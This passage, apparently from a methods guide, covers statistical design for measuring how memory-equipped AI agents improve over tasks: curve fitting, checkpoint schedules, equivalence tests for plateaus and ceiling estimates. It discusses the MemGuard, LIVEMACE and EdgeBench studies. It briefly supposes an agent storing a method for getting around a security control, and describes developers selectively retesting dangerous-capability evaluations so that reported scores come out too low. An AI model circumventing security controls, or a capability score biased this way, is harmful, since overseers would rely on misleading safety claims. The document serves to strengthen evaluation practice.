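R² is the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for. It is a weak guide to the right form because almost any rising curve gets a high R² on averaged scores that rise steadily. Averaging also removes scatter that no curve could explain, which raises R². In Harris's experiment, the exponential had an R² of 0.99 for the group and a mean of 0.30 for individual rats. Grouping each rat's trials in fives raised that mean to 0.54, although the behaviour was the same. Adding another constant to a curve can't lower its R², even if the constant only fits noise.

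A stricter test is to hold out some scores, fit the curve to the rest, and predict the held-out scores. The researcher should choose which scores to hold out based on the claim. Holding out scattered answers tests only whether the curve can fill gaps between known points. Holding out whole runs tests predictions for a new customer's agent. To test a forecast, the researcher should hold out the latest checkpoints.

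Information criteria instead penalise a curve for each constant it estimates. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

where p is the number of estimated constants and L is the likelihood at the best fit. Lower values are better, and differences below about 2 mean little. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, replaces 2p with p ln n, where n is the number of observations. For grouped data n is ambiguous. The invented study has six averages, 36 checkpoint scores or 3,600 answers, so the penalty per constant could be 1.8, 3.6 or 8.2. *Refining the Law of Practice* uses hierarchical Bayesian models and a comparison that allows for how flexible each form is, which avoids both averaging and a bias towards the most adaptable curve.

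Here are all three measures for the invented study. The third column gives the score each curve predicts at 320 tasks when fitted to only the first five checkpoints; the actual score was 37. The AIC values assume that each average has a standard error of 1.9 points, which is the chance variation expected from 600 answers, and they omit a constant shared by all the curves.

| Form | R² | Forecast for 320 tasks | AIC |
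|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.578 | 52.4 | 29.2 |
| Logarithmic | 0.924 | 41.4 | 8.5 |
| Power law | 0.878 | 42.8 | 11.3 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 0.999 | 37.7 | 6.1 |
| Saturating exponential | 0.989 | 35.5 | 6.7 |
| Logistic | 1.000 | 37.0 | 6.0 |
| Piecewise | 0.998 | 38.0 or 38.7 | 8.1 |
| Rise and decline | 0.999 | 36.4 | 6.0 |

The piecewise form has two forecasts because two positions of the bend fit the first five averages equally well. The linear form fails every test. Four other forms have AIC values within 0.7 of one another and forecast the last checkpoint to within 1.5 points, but their predictions for 10,000 tasks range from 21 to 40 percent. The held-out test covered only one doubling of experience, whereas 10,000 tasks is five doublings past the last checkpoint.

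The logarithmic curve's AIC is 2.5 above the best, too small a difference to dismiss the curve, especially since the calculation ignores differences between runs. A developer who claims that this agent will stay below 50 percent should therefore report the logarithmic forecast of 56 percent along with the logistic forecast of 38 percent.

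## How far apart to place the checkpoints

The invented study tests each run after 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 tasks. The best way to space six tests depends on the question. A schedule that measures average growth precisely may not show a bend in the curve, and one that shows the bend may miss a brief change late in the run.

### The best schedule for a straight line

Suppose a run's score rises in a straight line with x, the number of doublings since 10 tasks. The variance of its fitted slope is then

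σ² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one test, xⱼ is the position of checkpoint j, and x̄ is the mean position. Six evenly spaced checkpoints, from x = 0 to x = 5, have squared distances from the mean that add up to 17.5. Three tests at each end are all 2.5 doublings from the mean, so their sum is 37.5. With noise of 5 points, the slope's standard error falls from 1.20 to 0.82 points per doubling, or 68 percent of its former size.

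*Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* (Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick, 2024) recommends the same design for brain-imaging studies. A laboratory that can afford six measurements over three years and expects linear change should take three at the start and three at the end. Practice effects would make this design awkward for ability tests on people, but not for tests on frozen copies of an agent.

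Testing only at 10 and 320 tasks, however, cannot show curvature. The invented averages there would be 20 and 37 percent, which fit a steady rise, an early jump or a peak in between equally well. Brandmaier and colleagues advise at least four time points for curved growth. A simpler check uses three, with two tests at each end and two in the middle, at about 57 tasks. The sum is then 25 and the slope's standard error is 1.0. The invented agent would score about 4 points above the straight line at the middle checkpoint, and with six runs, test noise would give that gap a standard error of about 1.8 points. That is probably enough to detect the bend, though not to identify the curve.

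Lengthening a study also spreads the checkpoints, and the sum grows with the square of the span. Brandmaier and colleagues cite an ageing study with six waves over 13 years, where five waves would have given the same power if the study had lasted 12 days longer. With evenly spaced waves, the formula above puts the extra time at about nine months. When time is measured in doublings, an agent has to work much longer for the same benefit. Extending the invented runs from 320 to 640 tasks adds only one doubling, and improves the slope about as much as three extra tests per run, for about the same cost. The longer runs are still the better choice for most safety claims, because they also test the agent over a longer horizon.

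### More runs or more checkpoints

If the runs' true slopes have a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average slope over N runs is

√[(τ² + σ²/S) / N]

where S is the sum of squared distances from the previous formula. The table uses τ = 1 and σ = 5. The last column adds the 320 tasks each run completes to the 100 items in each test, on the assumption that a task and a test item cost the same.

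| Runs | Tests per run | S | Standard error of average slope | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6, evenly spaced | 17.5 | 0.64 | 5,520 |
| 6 | 12, evenly spaced | 29.5 | 0.55 | 9,120 |
| 6 | 6, half at each end | 37.5 | 0.53 | 5,520 |
| 10 | 6, evenly spaced | 17.5 | 0.49 | 9,200 |
| 12 | 6, evenly spaced | 17.5 | 0.45 | 11,040 |

Doubling the tests helps less than doubling the runs, because extra tests shrink only the σ²/S term. Even unlimited testing of six runs would leave a standard error of 0.41. If run 4 grows slowly because it stored a bad rule early, a hundred tests will measure its slow growth precisely but won't show how often other runs make the same mistake.

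Longer tests have the same limit. *Optimal Design for Estimating the Mean Ability over Time* (Freise, Holling and Schwabe, 2022) shows that adding items to repeated ability tests doesn't change the variation between people, and that only adding people can reduce its effect on the average. Still, using 200 items at each of the six checkpoints would reduce the standard error to 0.53, slightly lower than with 100 items at each of twelve checkpoints. This assumes that all the noise comes from luck on individual items.

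*Bayesian sample size determination for longitudinal intervention studies* (Lösener and Moerbeek, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated trials comparing growth in two groups. With 100 subjects and nine measurements each, 73 percent of trials gave convincing evidence of a real difference in growth. Taking 49 measurements over the same period raised that to 84 percent. Doubling the number of subjects instead raised it to 97 percent.

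The best balance between more runs and more tests per run depends on the resources each requires. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) compares designs at a fixed total cost, and finds that three to five repeat measurements are worthwhile only when a new subject costs much more than another measurement of an existing one. In the invented study, a new run and its first test take 420 attempts, and each further test takes 100. At that ratio, a researcher who wants only the average slope should use more runs and test each one less often. If each run lasted 10,000 tasks, extra tests would be worthwhile, because doubling them from six to twelve would add less than 6 percent to the number of attempts and cut the variance of the average slope by about 11 percent.

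### Even or logarithmic spacing

Six evenly spaced checkpoints between 10 and 320 tasks fall 62 tasks apart, at 10, 72, 134, 196, 258 and 320. Logarithmic spacing, which the invented study uses, doubles the number of tasks at each checkpoint. If growth is a straight line in doublings, the two schedules estimate it almost equally precisely, with sums of squared deviations of 17.0 for even spacing and 17.5 for logarithmic. The choice matters much more if growth is curved. With even spacing, the invented agent would make about 13 of its 17 points of progress before the second test, so the researcher would learn little about the early rise. With logarithmic spacing, the agent isn't tested between tasks 160 and 320, which is the second half of the run.

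Timmons and Preacher (2015), in *The Importance of Temporal Design*, compared schedules by simulation. They generated growth data for 50 people from six kinds of curve, tested them on 6, 11, 16 or 21 occasions, and either spaced the occasions evenly or concentrated them early, late, in the middle or at both ends. They repeated each combination 1,000 times. Their main findings were:

- For the slope of a straight line, testing at both ends was best and testing in the middle was worst.
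- For a parabola, testing at both ends gave the least precise estimate of curvature.
- For a power law, which bends most sharply near the start, early testing was best.
- For an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, late testing gave the most precise estimate of the ceiling and early testing the least precise.
- Extra occasions had diminishing returns. For one constant of an exponential curve, going from 16 to 21 evenly spaced occasions brought no significant gain in accuracy.

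Logarithmic spacing concentrates tests early, so it should be good for measuring how fast an agent initially learns and poor for measuring where it levels off. In the invented study, if the true curve is the fitted saturating exponential, switching from logarithmic to even spacing cuts the standard error of the ceiling by 21 percent and raises the standard error of the time scale by 68 percent. A claim that an agent cannot do something usually rests on the ceiling or the latest scores, so a developer making such a claim should move some of the early tests later.

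These results assume that the researcher knows the form of the curve. Timmons and Preacher fitted each data set with the form that had generated it and let only one constant vary between people. *Optimal Designs for Longitudinal and Functional Data* (2016) presents a more flexible method for choosing the few measurement times that best reconstruct whole trajectories, such as children's growth. The method needs existing data on how trajectories vary, which few agent studies have yet.

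### Testing the empty memory

An agent's score with empty memory is the natural baseline, but zero tasks can't be placed on a logarithmic axis because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Lösener and Moerbeek's example of logarithmic growth has this problem, since its first assessment is in week 0. A common fix is to add a constant to the number of tasks, but the choice of constant can greatly change the baseline's influence on the fitted line. If the invented study adds a baseline test and uses log₂(1 + k), where k is the number of tasks, the baseline alone accounts for 55 percent of the sum of squared distances. With log₂(1 + k/10), it accounts for 32 percent. One noisy baseline could therefore tilt the whole line. It is safer to report the baseline as a separate level and start the logarithmic line at 10 tasks, or to fit a curve that is defined at zero, such as the saturating exponential.

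Every run starts with the same empty memory, so one large baseline test can serve them all. The analysis must then treat that baseline as a single shared measurement, because an error in it shifts every run's apparent gain in the same direction.

When runs start at similar levels, early tests also add little to comparisons between them, and later tests are more useful. *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance* analyzes a study with five tests over four years, in which people's starting levels vary less than the test noise. With yearly tests, real differences between people account for 29 percent of the variance in measured slopes. By the same calculation, that share rises to 33 percent with tests at 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 years, and falls to 28 percent with tests at 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 4 years.

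### What happens between checkpoints

Suppose an agent does twenty tasks a day, and a website redesign at task 170 makes many of its notes wrong. The agent's score drops from 36 to 20 percent, then recovers by task 300 as it replaces those notes. Tests at 160 and 320 tasks give 36 and 37 percent, so they miss the drop, even though the owner got worse results for about a week.

A temporary rise in ability is worse for a claim that an agent can't do something. The agent might store a working method for getting around a security control, then lose it 40 tasks later when its memory drops old entries. If that period starts at a random time and the checkpoints are 160 tasks apart, there is only a one in four chance that a test falls within it.

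Wide gaps also make gradual learning look sudden. Timmons and Preacher describe research in which psychologists observed infants' motor skills every day. In the daily records, only 15.7 percent of skills went abruptly from absent to present, and most infants wavered between having a skill and not having it. When the psychologists kept only one observation a month, 92.7 percent of skills seemed to appear abruptly. Similarly, an agent that fails an item after 160 tasks and passes it after 320 may have been passing it on and off for some time.

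One remedy is to stagger the tests. All the runs might be tested at 10, 80 and 320 tasks, half of them also at 20 and 160, and the other half also at 40 and 240. A mixed-effects model can analyze both schedules together. Brandmaier, Ghisletta and von Oertzen (2020), in *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models*, study a related way to save money, deliberately skipping some waves for randomly chosen participants. Staggering helps most in detecting events that affect every run, such as a change to a shared website, but it helps less with a brief change in a single run because only that run's own tests can catch it.

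### Checkpoints triggered by events

Many memory systems compact their store when it gets too large, by merging, summarising or removing entries, so researchers can anticipate when this will happen. *MemGuard*, for example, starts summarising and archiving when it exceeds 384 active records for terminal and software tasks, or 512 for web tasks. A researcher can save one frozen copy just before compaction and another just after it, then test both on the same items. The agent completes no tasks in between, so a difference larger than test noise must come from the compaction.

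Compaction might instead change how fast the agent improves afterwards. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Study Design for Reducing Variances of Coefficient Estimators in Change-Point Models*, worked out where to place tests for a change in slope when its timing is known. Half of the tests should fall at the change, and the rest should be split between the two ends, with more at the end closer to the change. With ten tests and a change one-fifth of the way through, their formula gives four tests at the start, five at the change and one at the end. When the timing is uncertain, they spread the tests according to how likely each possible time is. Their model joins two straight lines at the change, so it doesn't allow for a sudden jump in score.

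Event-triggered tests should supplement a fixed schedule. A run that writes more notes will compact more often, so testing after each compaction would give that run more tests. If every test immediately followed a compaction, the curve would also show the agent only at those unusual moments.

### Schedules that react to scores

A researcher studying an agent can save a copy of its memory after every task and decide later which copies to test, which isn't possible with people. The copies take little storage; *MemGuard*'s memory, for example, was only about 3 megabytes at the end of its main experiments. If the score jumps between tasks 160 and 320 and the researcher has a copy for every fifth task, five more tests can narrow the jump to a five-task window by repeatedly halving the interval. This works only if the jump is large compared with the noise and the researcher has also saved any websites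 or files that have since changed.

Choosing tests in response to scores can bias the results. Suppose a developer repeats a dangerous-capability test whenever the score is more than 5 points above the agent's true level, but doesn't repeat tests that came out too low by chance. The errors then don't cancel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer repeats about 16 percent of tests. The reported score is too low by 0.6 points on average if the developer averages the two results, and by 1.2 points if the developer keeps only the second.

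Stopping early causes a similar problem. In the invented study, the agent gains 2 points between 80 and 160 tasks, and each average has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A researcher who ends the study as soon as the average fails to rise would stop at 160 tasks almost a quarter of the time, although the agent was still improving.

The simplest protection is to let only events and amounts of experience trigger extra tests. If scores can trigger them too, the researcher should write down the rule in advance and include every result in the mixed-effects model, which largely corrects for choices that depend only on recorded scores. Any jump found by searching the results needs retesting on new items, because the largest of many noisy differences usually overestimates the true change.

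### MemGuard's five checkpoints

*MemGuard* divides each stream of tasks into fifths and reports the cumulative average at the end of each fifth. Its longest experiment runs each method twice on 2,294 software issues, in the order people reported them. The table shows how many percentage points higher MemGuard's resolution rate was than that of ReasoningBank, the method that stores short lessons from past work.

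| Share of stream completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in cumulative average | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| Lead within the latest fifth | 0.00 | 0.66 | 4.04 | 4.25 | 5.88 |

The final lead in the cumulative average is only about half the lead in the last fifth. With equal fifths, readers can calculate the second row from the first. For example, the lead in the last fifth is 5 × 2.96 − 4 × 2.24, or about 5.8.

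Five equal windows are reasonable for showing that two methods diverge late in a long stream, but they are too coarse to show early learning because the first window averages over about 459 issues. They also don't show why the methods diverge. On a shorter stream of 500 software issues, one of MemGuard's memories ended with 342 active records. At that pace it would reach its limit of 384 after about 560 issues, early in the second window. Testing frozen copies from before and after that point could have shown whether one method pulled ahead because of how the two handle a full memory.

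The steady widening is also uncertain. With two runs per method, luck on individual issues could give each window's lead a standard error of up to about 2.3 points, so the rise from 4.04 to 5.88 may be chance. Each window contains different issues, and the long experiment has no memory-free control, so the lead could have grown because MemGuard improved, because ReasoningBank got worse, or because the later issues suited MemGuard better.

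### Planning a study on a fixed budget

Suppose a tester can afford 12,000 attempts, counting both tasks and test items, and wants to measure average growth up to 320 tasks.

1. Write down the claim, the largest amount of experience it covers and the longest acceptable gap between tests. Here the tester decides that no run should go more than 100 tasks without a test.
2. Run one pilot to 320 tasks and test it ten times. This costs 1,320 attempts and gives a rough idea of the noise and of where the curve bends. A single run cannot show how much runs differ, so the tester has to take a range of plausible values from other studies.
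3. Choose the number of runs before adding checkpoints. Ten runs with six 100-item tests each cost 9,200 attempts.
4. Place the checkpoints close together early on and at roughly even intervals later. Tests after 10, 20, 50, 120, 220 and 320 tasks meet the limit on gaps. With the same assumptions as before, the standard error of the average slope is 0.48, slightly better than with strict doubling.
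5. Use the remaining 1,480 attempts for 14 more tests. Four can measure the shared baseline, and ten can cover compactions, changed websites and surprising results.
6. Simulate the whole study with several forms of curve and several values for the variation between runs. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the standard error rises to 0.73, and the tester may want fewer tests and more runs. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2015), in *LIFESPAN*, provide a planning program for linear growth, and Timmons and Preacher's *Customizable R code* can compare schedules for curved growth.
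7. Fix the schedule and the rules for extra tests in writing before the main runs begin, and save a copy of each run's memory after every task.

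## Telling a plateau from slow growth

A plateau is a stretch of experience over which ability changes by less than a margin fixed in advance. The definition needs a margin because no study can show that growth is exactly zero. The stretch must also be specified, since "the agent has levelled off" could otherwise refer to the last hour or the next year. In the invented study, a testable claim would be that the agent's average score changes by less than 1 point per doubling of tasks completed between 80 and 320 tasks, or less than 2 points in all.

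The margin should depend on the claim that the plateau is meant to support. Suppose a developer needs the agent to stay below 50 percent up to 10,000 tasks. The agent averages 37 percent after 320 tasks, and 10,000 tasks is about five doublings away, so growth of 2.6 points per doubling would bring it to 50 percent. A margin of 1 point per doubling leaves room for error in the score and for runs that grow faster than average. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the late scores, because a margin chosen afterward could be set wide enough for almost any curve to count as flat.

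### Other ways to get a flat curve

Slow growth is the obvious alternative, and more runs and more items can separate it from a plateau. Three other explanations need different checks.

A test may be too hard or too easy to show change. If each doubling of experience multiplies the odds of success by 1.19, a score of 50 percent rises by about 4 points, but a score of 2 percent rises by less than 0.4. With a 1-point margin, the agent's results on the harder test would be classified as a plateau even though its odds of success were improving just as fast. The same problem occurs at 98 percent. Researchers can set the margin in log-odds, or add a procedure they know is effective to a frozen copy of the memory and check that the score rises.

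The *Continual Learning Exam* has this difficulty at its upper levels. The average checklist grows from 19 requirements at level 1 to 37 at level 5, and a submission must meet all of them. With feedback and a second try, the median system passed level 1 in 62.5 percent of tasks but completed all five levels in 8.3 percent. Qwen3.8-Max, running in the Hermes agent software, did better on the first three levels with feedback but stayed at 2.5 percent on level 5. This was three of 120 tasks, too few to tell whether feedback helped at that level.

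By contrast, the median pass rate across systems among tasks that reached each level rose from 55 percent at level 2 to 80 percent at level 5. The exam's developers warn that selection accounts for part of the rise, because the tasks that reach later levels are the ones that suit the agent. Selection alone can produce a convincing learning curve. Suppose an agent never learns, and passes 90 percent of levels in half the tasks and 30 percent in the other half. Its pass rate among the tasks that reach each of the five levels is 60, 75, 84, 88 and 89 percent, which looks like fast learning followed by a plateau.

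Forgetting can also cancel gains. Suppose that between 160 and 320 tasks an agent learns to solve eight new items and loses eight others because its memory is full. Its score stays the same, but the new items may include dangerous ones, and a larger memory might let growth resume. Comparing results item by item shows these changes. Some items will change from pass to fail by luck, so the researcher should also test the same frozen copy of the agent twice to see how many results change while its memory stays the same.

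### Memory in teams of agents

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, looked for lasting gains in teams of agents that worked through 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. They plotted the cumulative gain, which is the total score so far with memory minus the total without it. When the agents used the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the paper's own memory design, LLMA-Mem, finished 167 points ahead on coding and 322 ahead on research. They report that two earlier designs, MARBLE and A-Mem, drifted well below zero.

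On a plot of cumulative gain, a plateau in memory's benefit appears as a straight upward line, because memory helps by the same amount on every task. A flat stretch means that memory has stopped helping. LLMA-Mem's cumulative gain of 167 points averages about 1.7 per task, but the total doesn't show whether the benefit was growing. The score is also an average of separate ratings for the team's results and its communication. On the research tasks, LLMA-Mem's rating for results was slightly lower than without memory (75.1 against 75.5), so its whole gain there came from communication.

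MARBLE's averages on the research tasks suggest that an early benefit faded. It beat the memory-free team by 2.5 points on an average that gives early tasks extra weight, but by only 0.3 points on a plain average. The size of the decline is uncertain, because a large cumulative loss would probably have pulled the plain average below the memory-free team's.

### Benefits that arrive late

A pause before a jump is the hardest possibility to rule out, because the score really is flat until the jump. In the earlier example of a dangerous task that required ten skills, the agent failed the task at four checkpoints in a row while steadily learning the skills. Testing each skill separately would have revealed the progress.

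*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports some late benefits from memory. Five language models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with imaginary money from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Each model had one account with persistent memory and one without, and the accounts made decisions every four hours in the same live markets. The paper compares the whole month with the period from April 23 onwards. Because these periods overlap, the table uses the published returns to separate the earlier part of the month from the later part. It gives the return with memory minus the return without it, in percentage points.

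| Model | Entries stored by the end | First ten days | April 23 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | −1.5 | −4.9 |

A researcher who stopped on April 23 would have found memory useless or harmful for four of the five models, and three of those four then did better with it. But each figure comes from a single pair of accounts. GPT-5.4 never had more than one entry in its memory, yet the difference between its accounts with and without memory changed by 2.2 points, about as much as Gemini's, so changes of that size need not come from accumulating memory. The stored rules were also mostly cautious, such as waiting for confirmation before buying. In the later period the DeepSeek and Grok accounts without memory lost 1.9 and 2.9 percent, so an account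 that held cash would have outperformed them by nearly as much as the accounts with memory did.

A log of changes to memory can be more direct evidence of a plateau than a run of similar scores, though only until the agent stores something useful. If an agent's weights, tools and memory all stay the same, its expected score on held-out items can't change. GPT-5.4, for example, searched its memory 332 times and added one entry. In 88 percent of the decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed, it concluded that it had nothing new worth storing.

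### Why a non-significant slope proves nothing

Between 80 and 320 tasks, the invented averages are 34, 36 and 37 percent, a rise of 1.5 points per doubling. If each test has noise of 5 points and the runs' true slopes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for six runs is

√[(1² + 5²/2) / 6] = 1.5

The slope is one standard error above zero, which gives p = 0.36. Many researchers would report that the agent had stopped improving.

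Six runs give five degrees of freedom, so the 90 percent interval extends 2.015 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −1.5 to 4.5 points per doubling. It includes both zero and 3.4, the agent's average gain per doubling over the whole study. If the agent had continued to gain 3.4 points per doubling, a test at the 5 percent level would have been non-significant more than half the time.

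A non-significant result can arise either because there is no meaningful difference or because the study is too small or noisy to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Researchers often mistakenly assume there is no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. For safety claims, this mistake also creates a bad incentive, because a developer who tests fewer runs is more likely to find no significant growth.

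### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher starts by assuming that growth is large enough to matter, and concludes that there is a plateau only if the data contradict that assumption. With a margin of 1 point per doubling, the usual procedure has three steps:

1. Test the hypothesis that the slope is +1 or more.
2. Test the hypothesis that the slope is −1 or less.
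3. Conclude that the average score has reached a plateau only if both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5 percent level.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent interval to lie between −1 and +1. Drug regulators use a similar rule to decide whether two versions of a medicine are equivalent. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90 percent interval for the ratio between the two versions must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

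A slope can be significantly above zero and still pass an equivalence test, if growth is real but smaller than the margin. If it fails both tests, as the invented slope does, the data are inconclusive. An interval 6 points wide can't fit between margins 2 points apart, so this study had almost no chance of showing a plateau, even if the agent had stopped improving.

A claim that an agent cannot do something needs only the first of the two tests, because a falling score would not contradict it. The developer has to show that the upper end of the 90 percent interval is below +1. In the invented study it is 4.5, so the claim fails the test.

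Lakens gives a formula for the number of subjects an equivalence test needs. Applied to run slopes, it becomes

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (τ² + σ²/S) / Δ²

- Δ is the margin, here 1 point per doubling.
- τ² + σ²/S is the variance of the runs' fitted slopes, as before: here 1 from real differences and 12.5 from test noise.
- z₁ is 1.645, for tests at the 5 percent level.
- z₂ is 1.282, for an 80 percent chance of success when the true slope is zero.

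The result is 2.927² × 13.5, or about 116 runs. If each test had ten times as many items and all the noise came from luck on individual items, the noise variance would fall to 1.25 and about 20 runs would be enough. For the one-sided test, z₂ is 0.842.

| Test and true slope | Runs with 100 items per test | Runs with 1,000 items per test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, slope 0 | 116 | 20 |
| One-sided, slope 0 | 84 | 14 |
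| One-sided, slope 0.5 | 334 | 56 |

The smaller numbers are slightly too low because the formula uses the normal distribution instead of the t distribution. The last row shows how many runs it takes to distinguish slow growth from growth that just reaches the margin. Halving the difference between the two growth rates quadruples the number of runs.

Larger tests don't necessarily save much computation. If a task and a test item take the same amount of computation, 116 runs with three 100-item tests take about 72,000 attempts, and 20 runs with three 1,000-item tests take about 66,000. Giving the 100-item tests at 80, 320 and 1,280 tasks would need only 36 runs and about 57,000 attempts, because spacing the tests further apart makes each slope estimate more precise. The study's claim could also cover about four times as much experience.

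When researchers have no theoretical or practical reason for choosing a particular margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to study. That would be a poor rule for safety claims. With six runs, the margin would be about 4.4 points per doubling. This exceeds the agent's average growth over the whole study, so a developer could report a plateau while the agent was still improving at its usual rate.

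Even a successful test for a plateau applies only to average growth across runs. If that average is zero and the runs' slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point per doubling, about one run in six is still gaining more than 1 point per doubling.

### Estimating the ceiling

Another approach is to fit a curve with a ceiling and check how close the agent is to it. Before the curve has clearly bent, the data contain little information about where the ceiling is. Suppose each doubling adds a fixed fraction of the previous gain, as it does for the power law with a ceiling. With three scores, the ceiling is

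C = y₁ + g₁² / (g₁ − g₂)

where y₁ is the first score and g₁ and g₂ are the next two gains. The first three invented averages are 20, 26 and 31, so the gains are 6 and 5 and the estimated ceiling is 56 percent. If the middle average had been 27, the gains would have been 7 and 4 and the ceiling 36. If it had been 25, the second gain would have exceeded the first, and there would be no ceiling to estimate. Each average has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so luck could easily produce any of these answers.

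The formula is unstable because it divides by a small difference between two noisy gains. Other curves have a similar problem. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* points out that logistic growth is approximately exponential far below its ceiling. Early scores would therefore look much the same whether the ceiling was 60 percent or 90 percent.

A profile likelihood shows how precisely the data determine a ceiling. *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* describes the procedure. The researcher fixes the ceiling at one value, fits all the other constants, records the log-likelihood, and repeats this for a range of ceilings. The table below shows the result for the power law with a ceiling, fitted to all six invented averages. The second row is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best overall fit, and ceilings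 where it is below 3.84 fall inside the 95 percent interval.

| Ceiling (percent) | 35 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of fit | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The best estimate of the ceiling is about 40 percent, but the data can't rule out 100. They rule out ceilings much below 35 because the agent has already scored higher. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* calls a constant practically unidentifiable when its profile is this shallow, but notes that the cutoff is a matter of judgement.

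The profile also depends on the chosen curve. For the saturating exponential, the same six averages exclude any ceiling of 40 percent or more. A developer who fitted only that curve would report a narrow interval, but most of its precision would come from assuming that growth stops quickly. A good fit often doesn't show which curve is right. Browning and Simpson (2023), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, fitted several models of tumour growth to the same simulated measurements, and the predicted sizes looked the same. When the measurements were noisy enough, the Akaike information criterion couldn't distinguish most of the models either.

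### What a change-point model adds

A change-point model allows growth to change at a particular amount of experience, which the researcher estimates from the data:

score = a + bx + c × max(0, x − h)

The slope is b before the change at h and b + c after it. In a mixed-effects version, each run can have its own h, so the model can capture a sudden change in one run even if the average across runs changes gradually.

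For the invented averages, the best fit puts the change at about 52 tasks, where the slope falls from 5.5 to 1.5 points per doubling. The drop of 4 has a standard error of about 2, which understates the uncertainty because the researcher chose the position that fitted best. This is moderate evidence that growth slowed. To show that growth stopped, the researcher would have to run the equivalence test on b + c, the slope after the change. That slope is 1.5, the same value that was inconclusive before.

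Change-point models are most useful for estimating when a change happened, which the developer can then check against the run's records. If the estimated change coincides with the task at which the memory filled up, the full memory is a possible cause, and the developer can test this by giving some runs a larger memory. The models can't predict future changes.

### A plateau that ended

The 2003 outbreak of SARS in Toronto levelled off and then started again. SARS was a new and often severe respiratory disease. Hsieh and Cheng (2006), in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, analysed the cumulative number of cases with the Richards model, a flexible S-shaped curve:

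dI/dt = rI × [1 − (I/K)ᵃ]

I is the number of cases so far, r is the early growth rate, a adjusts the shape of the curve, and K is the ceiling. K was estimated on successive dates, each time from the data available by then.

| Data up to | Estimated ceiling (cases) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 60 | 55–65 |
| April 4 | 141 | 116–165 |
| April 14 | 143 | 137–148 |
| April 26 | 144 | 142–146 |

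The March 25 estimate used data only up to the bend in the curve, and its narrow interval was far from the actual size of the first wave. Ten days later the estimate was nearly right. By April 26 the curve had flattened, the count stood at 144, and the interval was only four cases wide. The outbreak went on to reach 249 cases in the Toronto area. Hsieh and Cheng conclude that it would have ended with the first wave if one infected patient had not gone undetected. That patient's infection led to a second wave centred on a hospital.

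The plateau in April was real, and the model described the first wave accurately. Its interval covered uncertainty about that wave and assumed that no new one would begin. Hsieh and Cheng proposed refitting the curve every day, treating any drift in the settled estimates as a sign of a new phase, and then fitting a second curve from the turning point. They say this could have detected the second wave by May 2, five days after cases began to accelerate. But the estimated ceiling had risen only from 144.1 to 144.8 by then, and the estimated date of the turning point didn't settle until May 18, so the warning would have been much easier to recognise in hindsight.

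An agent's plateau can end in a similar way. Growth may resume when the owner connects a new tool, when the developer raises the limit on stored notes, or when the agent in one run happens to find a procedure that makes many other tasks possible. A developer who reports a plateau should therefore specify the tools, memory settings and kind of work it applies to, and test the agent again when any of them changes. The developer can't predict a chance discovery, so some runs need to continue, with regular tests, after the average has levelled off.

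## EdgeBench: a close fit over 12 hours and what it predicts

In July 2026 ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, published results from about 38,000 hours of agent work and a formula that fits the average scores almost perfectly. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula a scaling law, after the equations that predict how much a language model improves with more training data and computing power. Such a law would be useful to anyone making an inability claim, because a few hours of testing might then replace weeks of it.

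### Twelve hours on a single task

EdgeBench has 134 tasks, including rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language, reconstructing the first detection of gravitational waves from raw data, and writing machine-checked proofs. For tasks with recorded human effort, experts took an average of 57 hours each. Five models attempted the tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. Each model made three independent 12-hour runs on every task.

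The agent works in one isolated environment and can submit its work to a judge in another. The judge runs hidden tests and returns scores or error messages. It also scores snapshots of the work at fixed intervals but hides those results from the agent, so the researchers can see progress between submissions without affecting the run. The agent's score at any time is its best so far.

Each run covers one task, and nothing carries over to the next run, so EdgeBench measures progress within a long task, not memory accumulated across tasks. It also has no held-out items, so a rising curve shows only that a program or a proof got better, which could happen even if the agent learned nothing it could use elsewhere. For research on agents that accumulate memory, EdgeBench is mainly useful as a test of the statistical method, because it has far more runs than most studies and a curve that fits them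 well.

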